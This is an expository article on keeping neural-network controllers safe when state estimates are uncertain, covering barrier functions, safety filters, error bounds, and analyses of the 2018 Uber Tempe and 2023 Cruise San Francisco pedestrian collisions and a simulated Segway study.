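# Safety under state uncertainty in deep learning-based control

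## States, estimates and worst-case safety

A controller is the program that decides, many times a second, how a machine steers, brakes or heats. In deep learning-based control, a neural network does some or all of that work. It may convert camera images directly into steering commands, or it may only estimate a few values, such as the distance to the car in front, and leave the decision to conventional software. Engineers define safety in terms of physical quantities like distance, speed or temperature, but in both designs the controller has to infer these from sensor readings, and the inference is always somewhat wrong. Researchers who study safety under state uncertainty try to determine how large the error can get and how much caution will make up for it.

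Testing alone provides only weak evidence that a neural network controller is safe. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol et al., 2026) cites estimates that automated driving would need hundreds of millions of test miles to demonstrate the safety levels commonly required of it, because dangerous situations are rare. Proving properties of the network itself is also hard, since its behaviour is learned from data rather than specified in equations. The usual approach is to leave the network largely unanalysed and build a mathematical safety argument around it.

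### What the controller knows

The *state* of a system is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs and disturbances, determine how it will evolve. For a car driving straight towards a stationary obstacle, the state is the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. The *safety-defining state* is the part of the state that determines whether the system has failed or can still avoid failing. For the car this includes both d and v, but for a kitchen robot it might be a single temperature, even though the full state also includes dozens of joint angles and positions.

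The *observation* is the sensor output, such as a camera image. An *estimator*, which may be a neural network or a filter, turns observations into an estimate of the state. Control engineers call it an *observer* when it is a dynamical system that takes the measurements as input. Suppose the car's estimator estimates that an obstacle is 30 m away and that the car's speed is 15 m/s (54 km/h), and the brakes can slow the car by 5 m/s every second.

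A learned controller can lack the safety-defining state for several reasons. Sometimes no sensor measures it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a cooking robot that must not overheat a pan or spill from an opaque bottle, although its colour camera registers neither the pan's temperature nor the bottle's contents. Sometimes an object blocks the view, as when a parked van hides a pedestrian from the car. In other cases the image contains the information, but the controller has to extract it from the pixels. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) assumes that each image corresponds to exactly one state, so a perfect decoder would recover the state, but a decoder learned from data makes errors.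 Finally, some quantities depend on the past. A single photograph of a road shows distances but not speeds, so the estimator has to compare several frames to find out how fast anything is moving.

These situations differ in how much a bound on the error can help. Kim and colleagues separate *known unknowns* from *unknown unknowns*. If a designer has listed temperature among the state variables, the controller can keep an estimate of it and of how uncertain that estimate is. A network that learns its own internal representation (a *latent*) from colour images may contain nothing that corresponds to temperature. In that case there is no estimate to bound, so the methods described below cannot be applied.

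### From failure to the point of no return

The *failure set* contains the states that count as failures, which for the car are collisions (d ≤ 0). An action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state from which failure is certain, so it is not enough to stay out of the failure set at this instant. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, illustrate it with a drone that has hit nothing yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

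The larger *unsafe set* contains all the states from which the worst disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does. Much of the literature calls it the *backward reachable tube*. At 15 m/s, braking at 5 m/s², the car needs v²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 m to stop. If it can only brake, every state with that speed and 22.5 m or less to go is in the unsafe set, including states with a good deal of empty road still ahead.

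A *safety value function* measures how far a state is from trouble in this stricter sense. It gives the smallest margin to failure over the future, when the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst:

V(x) = max over u, min over w, min over t of ℓ(x(t))

Here x is the present state and x(t) the state t seconds later. The function ℓ measures the margin to the failure set, positive outside it and zero or negative inside. The letters u and w stand for the controller's actions and the disturbances over the whole period. As Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, set it out, the states with V(x) of zero or less are exactly the unsafe set. Engineers usually compute V backwards in time from the failure set, by solving a partial differential equation. The car needs no such machinery.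 With ℓ equal to the distance and no disturbance, the best available plan is to brake fully at once, and

V(d, v) = d − v²/10.

At 30 m and 15 m/s this gives 30 − 22.5 = 7.5 m, so the car can hold its speed for another half second before it has to brake with full force.

Control barrier functions are a second tool for the same job. The designer picks a function h that is non-negative on a chosen safe set, away from all failures, and requires that at every state in the set some permitted action u satisfies

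ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that action and α is a positive constant. (The general definition allows any increasing function of h that is zero at zero.) Well inside the set, h is large and the inequality lets it fall quickly. At the edge, where h = 0, it may not fall at all, so a system that starts in the set and obeys the inequality never leaves.

The car's V can serve as h. The distance shrinks at a rate of v, while braking at u shortens the stopping distance at a rate of v·u/5, so ḣ = −v(1 − u/5). With α set to 1 per second, the inequality requires braking of at least 5(1 − h/v), which is 2.5 m/s² at 30 m and 15 m/s. The required braking rises smoothly to the full 5 m/s² as the margin falls to zero. Hsu and colleagues point out that a safety value function is always a valid control barrier function where it is smooth. Both are hard to find for complicated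 systems. A barrier function found by other means usually covers a smaller set of states, and a value function approximated by a neural network doesn't come with the safety guarantee.

Either function can be used to build a *safety filter*, a component that passes on a controller's proposed action when it is safe and otherwise changes or replaces it. Hsu and colleagues divide every such filter into a monitor, a way of intervening and a fallback strategy that the monitor keeps available. A filter built on V typically lets the proposed action through until V is about to reach zero, then switches to the safest action. A filter built on a barrier function solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find, among the actions that satisfy the inequality, the one closest to the proposed action. Neither filter depends on how the proposed action was chosen, so a filter can wrap a deep policy,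 and engineers can retrain the policy without redoing the safety argument.

### Three steps

All of this assumes that the state is known. Van Dolderen (2025), in *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, explains that the proof fails if the filter uses an estimate instead, because the inequality then holds at the estimated state, while safety depends on whether it holds at the true one. In the car example, a switching filter waits to brake until the estimated distance is 22.5 m and the estimated speed is 15 m/s. If the obstacle is actually 20.5 m away and the car is travelling at 16 m/s, it needs 25.6 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, add that the error changes as new measurements arrive, so a margin that is large enough now may be too small a second later.

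The remedy that most of the cases share has three steps.

1. Bound the error. Establish a set that contains the difference between the estimate and the true state. This *error bound* may vary with the observation.
2. Form the *consistent set*: all states the system could be in, given the estimate and the error bound.
3. Choose an action by its worst case over the consistent set. With a barrier function, this means an action u that satisfies ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x) at every state x in the set.

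Dean and colleagues state this condition for learned estimators that work from images. *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same condition and turns it into an optimization problem that a computer can solve at each time step.

If the car's distance estimate can be off by up to 2 m and its speed estimate by up to 1 m/s, the consistent set is a rectangle from 28 to 32 m and from 14 to 16 m/s. The worst corner is 28 m at 16 m/s, where the margin is 28 − 25.6 = 2.4 m. If the speed estimate can be off by up to 2 m/s, the worst corner is 28 m at 17 m/s, and the margin is 28 − 28.9 = −0.9 m.

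| Errors up to | Worst consistent state | Margin | Time left before full braking | Braking the barrier inequality demands now (α = 1 per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30 m, 15 m/s | 7.5 m | 0.5 s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 2 m and 1 m/s | 28 m, 16 m/s | 2.4 m | 0.15 s | 4.25 m/s² |
| 2 m and 2 m/s | 28 m, 17 m/s | −0.9 m | none | about 5.3 m/s², more than the brakes can give |

In the last row, the car needed to start braking earlier. If the worst state is the true one, even full braking from this moment ends in a collision at 3 m/s. The estimate is the same in all three rows, 30 m and 15 m/s, so the difference between an unhurried approach and an emergency comes entirely from how tightly the engineers can bound the error.

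Many methods take the shortcut of "inflating the obstacle", treating it as larger by the greatest position error. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, define a tightened margin of this kind, the minimum of ℓ over every error the bound allows. In the example, moving the obstacle 2 m closer reduces the car's margin from 7.5 to 5.5 m, but a speed error of 1 m/s removes another 3.1 m, which enlarging the obstacle does not account for. Jahanshahi and Chen therefore also treat the effect of the error on the estimate's own motion as a disturbance.

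The drawback of the scheme is *conservatism*, the extent to which a method refuses actions or states that are in fact safe. If the estimate in the last row is exact, the car brakes hard even though it has 7.5 m to spare. Van Dolderen shows a robot that stops permanently in front of a passage wide enough for it, because the inflated obstacles on either side close the gap.

Some conservatism comes from how the worst case is calculated and has little to do with the uncertainty. Tan and colleagues give an example with a single state variable x, estimated at 1 and known to lie between 0.95 and 1.05. The action u must satisfy the barrier inequality a(x)u + b(x) ≥ 0. Over that interval, a ranges from about −0.18 to 0.22 and b from about −0.10 to 0.46. If a designer takes the worst a and the worst b separately, no action satisfies the inequality. But those two values never occur at the same state,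 and u = 2 works at every state in the interval. When a worst-case method finds no safe action, the reason may be that it combined values that cannot occur together.

### One action for every consistent state

The third step requires a single action that is safe in all the consistent states. Having a different safe action for each state is not enough, because the controller cannot determine which state it is in and therefore which action to take.

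In the braking example this makes no difference, because harder braking is safer in every state. Now suppose the road has two lanes, the car is straddling the line between them, and the obstacle blocks one lane, but fog hides which one. The car is 20 m from the obstacle and moving at 15 m/s. It is too close to stop, but a swerve needs only 12 m. Steering right is safe if the obstacle is on the left, and steering left is safe if it is on the right. Every consistent state therefore has a safe action, but no single action is safe in all of them, because steering left, steering right and braking each end in a collision in at least one of the two.

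A controller can reach this situation while passing every individual safety check. At 20 m, the safety value function, which now accounts for the swerve, is positive in both states because it assumes the controller knows the true state when choosing an action. Lin and colleagues note that removing this assumption changes the underlying game and requires a new value function. In the two-lane example, a driver who could see the lane might wait until 12 m, but the uninformed car has to start braking before the distance falls to 22.5 m, while braking is still safe in both states.

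Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, define a common admissible set, the intersection of the safe actions over all states that the observations have not excluded. When that set is empty, the filter has to hand control to a fallback whose safety engineers have established separately. The alternatives are to design the system so that the ambiguous states never arise, or to keep it where a common action exists. Wan and colleagues also prove that no clever rule for admitting actions gets around the difficulty. Take an action that is safe in one state and unsafe in another. Let r be the chance that the rule admits something unsafe in the second state, m the chance that it withholds the action in the first, and δ the total variation distance between the observations in the two states, a number from 0 (identical statistics) to 1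 (perfectly distinguishable). Then

r + m + δ ≥ 1.

In fog so thick that δ = 0, a rule with a 1 percent risk of allowing a swerve into the obstacle must block at least 99 percent of safe swerves. If the fog thins until δ = 0.6, the minimum drops to 39 percent. Engineers can lower the minimum further only by improving the sensing or accepting a higher risk of allowing an unsafe swerve.

The common admissible set also matters because a deep policy often proposes several actions, or tries again after a refusal. Wan and colleagues consider a filter that tests each proposal separately, with a 5 percent chance of wrongly admitting a dangerous one. If all the proposals are dangerous and the tests are independent, the chance of admitting at least one is 40 percent for ten proposals and 92 percent for fifty. A filter that first computes which actions are safe for the whole consistent set avoids this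 problem, however many actions the policy proposes.

An action that is safe for every state consistent with the current observations may still lead to a set of consistent states that has no such action. Hsu and colleagues describe a case in which this cannot happen. A robot that knows its own position moves through an unmapped building where nothing else moves. The filter accepts an action only if the robot could afterwards brake to a halt within the space its sensors have already found to be free. Braking is therefore safe whatever stands in the unseen part. Further observations can only enlarge the known free space, so the robot can always brake safely. By the same rule, the car with 15 m of visible road should drive at no more than about 12 m/s. The proof assumes that obstacles stay still, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

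### How firm the bound is, and for how long

The three steps make the safety argument depend on the error bound, which can be deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic bound holds in every case that satisfies its assumptions, for instance that the sensor noise never exceeds a known limit, so the safety argument contains no probabilities. A probabilistic bound holds with a stated probability, such as 95 percent, so it can fail even when every assumption is correct. A deterministic bound is hard to justify for neural networks that read images, because nobody can list all the images the network might receive. Engineers therefore often calibrate a bound on recorded errors, using methods such as conformal prediction.

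Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for cars, where extreme events are rare enough for a statistical assessment to miss. One reason is that a percentage averages over different conditions. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the true error lies inside the stated bound. If 5 percent of a car's driving happens in heavy rain, a bound that always fails in heavy rain and always holds otherwise has 95 percent coverage. Separate bounds on each quantity are also less likely to all hold at once. Wan and colleagues calculate that thirteen independent 95 percent intervals are all correct only 51 percent of the time, so the bound has to cover the whole state jointly.

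Safety guarantees also differ in the length of time they cover. Under a guarantee for one moment, the system is safe at any given instant with, say, 99 percent probability. Under a guarantee for a whole run, it stays safe from start to finish with that probability, which is what a passenger would want to know. Suppose an error bound holds with 99 percent probability at each instant, and a filter makes ten decisions a second, or 600 a minute. If the errors were independent, the bound would hold throughout the minute with a probability of about 0.2 percent. The true figure could be far higher because real errors tend to cluster, as when a camera facing the low sun gives bad images for seconds on end. A broken bound also need not cause a collision. But the guarantee for each moment is not enough to determine how safe the whole run is. If engineers do not know how the errors depend on each other,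 they can only add up the risks. Guaranteeing 99 percent for the minute then requires a bound with a failure probability of at most 1 in 60,000 per decision.

The alternative is to bound the estimation error over the whole run from the outset. Wan and colleagues show that the safety argument then needs only one allowance for estimation error, however many decisions the run contains. Jahanshahi and Chen obtain such a bound from a set of recorded runs, using the largest error in each. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) takes a type of barrier function that gave guarantees only at single moments and extends it to a whole mission. It uses the fact that a system is safe throughout an interval exactly when its smallest margin in that interval is safe. Paudel and Borquez prove the guarantee for single moments but leave the guarantee for the whole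 trajectory as an open problem.

Even a bound for the whole run may cover only the moments when the estimator produces a new estimate. At 15 m/s and ten images a second, the car travels 1.5 m between images, which is most of the 2.4 m margin in the middle row of the table. Jahanshahi and Chen cover the time between measurements by using a limit on how fast the error can grow, so their error bound widens after each measurement and shrinks back at the next.

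## Two collisions in which a self-driving car misjudged the scene

The error bounds described so far apply to numbers such as distance and speed. Driving software also keeps a list of the objects around the car, which may mislabel an object or omit it. Such errors contributed to two collisions with pedestrians, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and in San Francisco in 2023. In both cases the sensors had registered the person.

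### Tempe, March 2018

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a main road, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The table follows the timeline in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car travelled at about 20 m/s (44 mph) for most of the period shown in the table.

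| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none, not in the car's way | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, which measures distance by laser) | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane | none |
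| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | none |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | emergency, braking withheld for 1 second |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | audible alert, gradual slowdown planned |

Safety depended on the woman's sideways motion, which determined whether she would be in the car's lane when the car arrived. The sensors first detected her from about 107 m away, and her positions over time would have shown that she was walking steadily across the road. The software failed to use these positions because of how it predicted paths. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, each prediction combined the object's earlier positions with a "goal" that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane normally had the goal of travelling along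 it. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and lost any measure of its speed, so after most changes it predicted that the object would stay where it was. When a label lasted long enough for a history to build up, the goal attached to it was wrong, so the software predicted that the woman would travel along the lane she was crossing. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and even then it would not have given her the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people doing so.

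Uber's rules for emergencies then delayed braking for most of the remaining time. An emergency was any situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. The software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but it gave no alert when that second began. Afterwards it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 17 m/s (39 mph).

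### San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, crossed an intersection in San Francisco alongside a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian had entered the far crosswalk against the signal and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

The main public account is an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, along with a technical annex by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise commissioned both, and parts of the annex are blacked out. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from the two documents and advised readers to assume that both present the company as favourably as possible.

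The software had tracked the pedestrian correctly for more than half a minute, but the tracking became intermittent after the Nissan hit her. The car braked because it detected something in the space ahead, but it issued the command only a quarter of a second before contact. The car hit her at 8.3 m/s (18.6 mph), its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.8 seconds after first touching her.

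From then on, the safety-defining variable was whether a person lay under the car or in its path. The collision software registered an impact and used the latest tracking data to determine which side of the car had been hit. At that moment the lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The resulting track placed the pedestrian beside the car, so the software classified the impact as a side collision.

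Because the car classified the impact as a side collision, it followed a milder response that Cruise had specified, which was to pull over to the outermost lane, clear of traffic. After a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the stored map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software did not classify the spot as a valid place to stop. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved off again and dragged the pedestrian about 6 m (20 feet) at up to 3.4 m/s (7.7 mph).

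By this point, the sensors had collected more evidence. Her feet and lower legs stayed in view of a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not label or track them. Her body was resisting the car's motion, which made the left rear wheel spin. The car finally stopped when a fault check detected that this wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the others. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 m (100 feet).

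California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and has since ceased operations, according to the *ODI Resume* (2025) from NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator.

### Would a worst-case rule have changed the outcome?

The investigators did not consider this question in terms of consistent sets, so the answers below are an analysis based on their figures, not their findings. Neither Uber nor Cruise claimed a bound on its software's errors, so the collisions do not show such a bound failing. Estimation errors were only part of the cause. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause in Tempe. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, the pedestrian's impaired decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight. In San Francisco, the Nissan's driver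 struck the pedestrian first and fled.

In Tempe, a wider bound on the woman's position would have helped little until she was almost in the car's lane. The consistent set needed to include different kinds of motion. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the lane to the car's left, where an object could have been a vehicle travelling along the lane, something stationary, or a person walking across. The worst case was a person walking across, who at 1.5 m/s would cross the 4.1 m lane in under three seconds and reach the car's lane before the car passed.

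Under Uber's limits for non-emergency braking, the car needed about 41 m to stop from 44 mph, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact. By then the sensors had been detecting the woman for more than three seconds. A worst-case rule that kept a crossing pedestrian in the set of possible states would have stopped the car in time within those limits.

Two simulations suggest that the crash was avoidable. Uber replayed the sensor data through later software that keeps an object's history when its label changes and allows for people crossing anywhere. This version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The later software used a better estimate of the scene and no worst-case rule, so the replay shows only that the sensor data were good enough. Volvo simulated the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had arranged to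 switch off whenever its own software was driving. The car began braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's path, because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo's model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

The worst-case argument can fail if the list of possibilities is incomplete. Uber's designers had not included crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. If they had built a consistent set from the same list of goals, its worst case could have been as harmless as the prediction the software made.

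After the San Francisco impact, the pedestrian could have been in front of the car, beside it, underneath it or thrown clear. The lidar did not cover the space under the car, so the data did not rule out that she was there. Unlike the car in fog that cannot tell which lane is blocked, this car had an action that was reasonable in every state consistent with its data, which was to stay put. Driving off was disastrous if she was underneath. Koopman recommends much the same rule, that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be under it, is unambiguous. Exponent observes that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

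An ordinary bound on the pedestrian's position might have been enough at the moment of impact. The left front wheel ran over her, so she was probably near the car's front corner, and a modest allowance for error would have covered both a frontal and a side collision. After the impact, the software had no track of her, so it had no position estimate to bound. A worst-case rule then has to keep the missing person in the consistent set until the sensors show where she is.

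Cruise had already applied this kind of caution to labels. Its collision software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable road user, so Exponent concluded that the unstable labelling did not contribute to the pullover. However, the software relied on a single estimate of the struck object's position.

It is less clear whether a worst-case rule would also have prevented the first impact. Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before the car reached the pedestrian would have been early enough to avoid her. The Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before that contact, so a rule that allowed for a person being thrown into the next lane would have left about two seconds to spare. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the car might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her, which seems inconsistent with its own figures. The car's software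 checked only whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would enter the car's path, and did not account for a collision between them. Cruise employees later described the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as an "insane hypothetical", according to the report that Koopman examined.

### The cost of stopping for every possibility

A car that acted on every possibility would hardly move. At 44 mph and within Uber's braking limits, it would have to slow down for anyone within about 3 m of its lane, which on many streets includes everyone on the sidewalk. A person that close, walking at 1.5 m/s, could step in front of the car before it could stop.

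Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay could be technically reasonable, but found that it reduced safety, particularly in combination with the decision not to brake hard when a collision was unavoidable. Needless braking has risks too. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB does not attribute these to unnecessary braking.

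After the Tempe crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages and then removed it, and reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms. This is encouraging but weak evidence about faster roads, because when the NTSB reported in late 2019, Uber had resumed testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph.

The objection is strongest for people who might step into the road, but the woman in Tempe was already in it. She had been walking across for several seconds, and a system that kept her earlier positions could have ruled out that she was a stationary object or a vehicle following the lane. The main remaining possibilities were that she would keep walking or stop. A car that braked for her would not have needed to brake for everyone on the sidewalk.

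Caution would have caused even less disruption in San Francisco, because a rule about moving off after hitting a pedestrian rarely applies. NHTSA counted five collisions among 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians. Cruise had a reason to clear the road quickly, since its stranded cars had blocked traffic and drawn heavy criticism. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have shaped the design, but argues that a short wait for remote staff would still have been justified. The remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already dragging the pedestrian by then.

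## A Segway balanced from camera images

In 2020, Dean and colleagues designed a camera-based controller that relies on an explicit error bound, unlike the software in those two cars. They tested it on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled robot that falls over unless its motors keep correcting its balance.

The Segway moves along a straight line while a fixed virtual camera films it. Its state x consists of its position, its pitch (how far it leans) and the rates at which both change. The *image map* p turns x into an image y = p(x). Nobody can write a formula for p, because it depends on the lens, the lighting and the robot's appearance. Dean and colleagues assume that p has an inverse q. Since q is also unknown, engineers train a model q̂ on labelled images to approximate it. The estimate x̂ = q̂(y) differs from x by some error, and for each image the engineers must know an *error set* that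 contains this error. The size of the largest error in the set is ε.

### What an error costs

The barrier inequality has the form

a(x)·u + b(x) ≥ 0,

where u is the input (here the torque on the wheels). The factor a(x) is the effect of each unit of input on the rate at which the barrier function h changes. The term b(x) is everything else: the rate at which h would change without any input, plus αh(x).

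To make the inequality hold at the true state when only the estimate is known, Dean and colleagues use *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how steeply a function can change. If a has the Lipschitz constant L_a, its values at two states differ by at most L_a times the distance between them. Moving from the estimate to the true state therefore lowers b by at most εL_b and lowers a·u by at most εL_a‖u‖, where ‖u‖ is the size of the input. An input is safe at every state in the consistent set if it satisfies

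a(x̂)·u + b(x̂) ≥ ε(L_b + L_a‖u‖).

A function h is a *measurement-robust control barrier function* if such an input always exists. The error requires a safety margin with a fixed term, εL_b, and a term proportional to the size of the input, εL_a‖u‖. The second term is needed because an error in the state also causes an error in the predicted effect of the input. A larger input magnifies this error, so increasing the input does not always compensate for uncertainty.

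The braking car from the first section shows how cautious this condition can be. There a = v/5 and b = d − v²/10 − v, so L_a is 0.2, and L_b is about 4.3 if the car never exceeds 16 m/s. Errors of up to 2 m in distance and 1 m/s in speed give an ε of about 2.24, in a measure that mixes metres with metres per second. At an estimated 30 m and 15 m/s, the condition becomes 3u − 7.5 ≥ 9.7 + 0.45u, which requires braking at 6.7 m/s². This exceeds the brakes' limit of 5 m/s², although the worst state in the consistent set requires only 4.25 m/s². The condition requires more braking mainly because it assumes that a and b both change as steeply as they can in the most harmful direction.

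An ordinary filter has an inequality that is linear in u, so its optimisation problem is a quadratic program. With the ‖u‖ term, the inequality instead requires a multiple of the length of u not to exceed a linear function of u. The filter must then solve a *second-order cone program*, named after the *second-order cone*, which is the set of pairs of a number s and a vector z with ‖z‖ ≤ s. This program is still convex, meaning that any weighted average of two inputs that satisfy the condition also satisfies it. Standard software can therefore find the best input quickly without getting stuck on a worse one.

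If no input satisfies the condition, the program has no solution. Engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the condition at a high penalty. The filter then always returns an input, but it no longer guarantees safety.

### How accurate the estimator has to be

Engineers can also read the condition as a specification for the perception system. Suppose the input has no limits. If ‖a(x̂)‖ is greater than εL_a, every additional unit of input in the right direction gains more than the error can cost, so a large enough input works. If b(x̂) is greater than εL_b, the system is safe without any input. At least one of these has to be true, so the error must satisfy

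ε < max{ ‖a(x̂)‖/L_a , b(x̂)/L_b }.

This limit depends on the estimate, and engineers who are still planning how to train the estimator do not know what it will return. They need a limit for each true state. The estimate may lie ε away from the true state, so ‖a(x̂)‖ may be smaller than ‖a(x)‖ by εL_a. To leave more than εL_a even then, ‖a(x)‖ has to exceed 2εL_a. The same reasoning applies to b, so the error at x has to stay below

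ε̄(x) = max{ ‖a(x)‖/(2L_a) , b(x)/(2L_b) }.

The factor of two comes from counting the error once for the distance between the true state and the estimate, and again for the margin the filter adds around the estimate.

Because the formula assumes unlimited inputs, it can overstate the tolerable error. For the car at 15 m/s, it gives 7.5, more than three times the error of 2.24 for which the brakes were already too weak.

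For the Segway, even unlimited torque would not always help, because the robot must avoid falling both forwards and backwards. If θ is the pitch measured from the balance point and θ̇ its rate of change, the two barrier functions are

h₁ = k(c − θ) − θ̇ and h₂ = k(c + θ) + θ̇,

where c is the largest allowable lean and k is a positive constant. The closer the robot comes to leaning by c, the more slowly it may tip further. Any torque that makes h₁ rise faster makes h₂ rise more slowly by the same amount. Adding the two robust conditions cancels the useful effect of the torque but leaves its cost:

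b₁ + b₂ ≥ 2ε(L_b + L_a‖u‖).

The error can therefore never exceed (b₁ + b₂)/(2L_b), however strong the motors are.

Dean and colleagues turn the tolerable error into a rule for collecting training data. They assume that the error of the learned estimator at x is at most

Lγ + σ/√n(x),

where n(x) is the number of training states within a distance γ of x, and L and σ are constants. The first term is there because the neighbouring examples belong to slightly different states. The second comes from noise in the labels, which averages out as the number of neighbours grows. Keeping the sum below the tolerable error requires

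n(x) > ( σ / (ε̄(x) − Lγ) )².

For example, if Lγ is 0.1 and σ is 1, a state with a tolerable error of 0.3 needs more than 25 training examples nearby, and one with a tolerable error of 0.15 needs more than 400. Where the tolerable error is below 0.1, no number of examples is enough, and the engineers have to use a smaller neighbourhood. An evenly spaced data set therefore has more images than necessary in some places and too few in others.

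The assumed error formula is the weakest part of this argument. Dean and colleagues derive it for a simple estimator that averages the labels of similar training images. Even for that estimator, the formula holds only with high probability for any one image, and extending it to all images at once is difficult. They offer it as a simplified model of what a neural network would do.

The idea that error stays small near training data comes from an earlier paper. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, studied systems with known linear dynamics. They assume that the error of the learned estimator grows by at most S for each unit of distance from a training state. If the error at the training states themselves is at most R, then at a distance D it is at most R + S·D. This helps only if the system stays close to its training data, which in turn depends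 on the error, because a controller that acts on bad estimates strays from its planned path. Suppose the plan stays within D₀ of the data, and each unit of estimation error moves the system at most G units further away. Then D is at most D₀ + G times the error, and substituting this into the first bound gives

error ≤ (R + S·D₀) / (1 − S·G).

The bound requires S·G to be less than 1, and the system must also stay in the region where the limit S applies. Otherwise a larger error can lead to a larger deviation, which leads to an even larger error. For one class of systems, the 2019 paper proves that without this requirement, an error function that stays within the limit S can make the system unstable.

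The same paper includes tests in the driving simulator CARLA. One estimator was a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 dashboard images, and another matched visual features against a small set of stored images. Controllers designed to satisfy the requirement stayed close to the training data, while standard designs drifted away from it until perception failed. As in the 2020 paper, S comes from sampling, with a margin that depends on an assumption about smoothness.

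The 2019 guarantee requires training data only along the planned route. The 2020 rule requires data throughout the safe set, but it applies to nonlinear systems and accounts for where an error would be hardest to correct. Both assume the image map is the same in use as in training, so neither covers unfamiliar images, such as those taken in different light.

### The simulation

In the first test, which used no images, Dean and colleagues subtracted a constant 0.2 (about 11 degrees, if the unit is the radian) from the true pitch and set ε to 0.2. Starting from the same state, the Segway left the safe set with an ordinary barrier filter but stayed inside with the robust filter.

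The second test used an estimator of position and pitch trained on 800 labelled images, which covered a grid of values for both. The estimator used kernel ridge regression, which predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples. The labels came from simulated motion sensors, with random noise of standard deviation 0.1. The camera supplied 15 images a second, and ε was again 0.2. The Segway left the safe set under the ordinary filter but stayed inside it under the robust filter. The test did not examine learned estimates of the two rates, because a single image does not show speed.

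The largest estimation error was 0.183 in the run with the ordinary filter and 0.201 in the run with the robust one. The ordinary filter failed despite the smaller error, which counts in favour of the robust filter. But 0.201 is just above the assumed limit of 0.2, so the safety theorem did not strictly cover the run in which the robot stayed safe. The caution built into the condition could easily have absorbed the excess, but it still shows that the limit on the estimator's error was assumed rather than proven.

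The Lipschitz constants have a similar weakness because Dean and colleagues estimated them from the steepest slope between neighbouring points on a grid around the balance point. Sampling can underestimate the true maximum slope but never overestimate it, so any sampling error makes the safety margin too small. The evidence is also thin because each test compares one simulated run of each filter.

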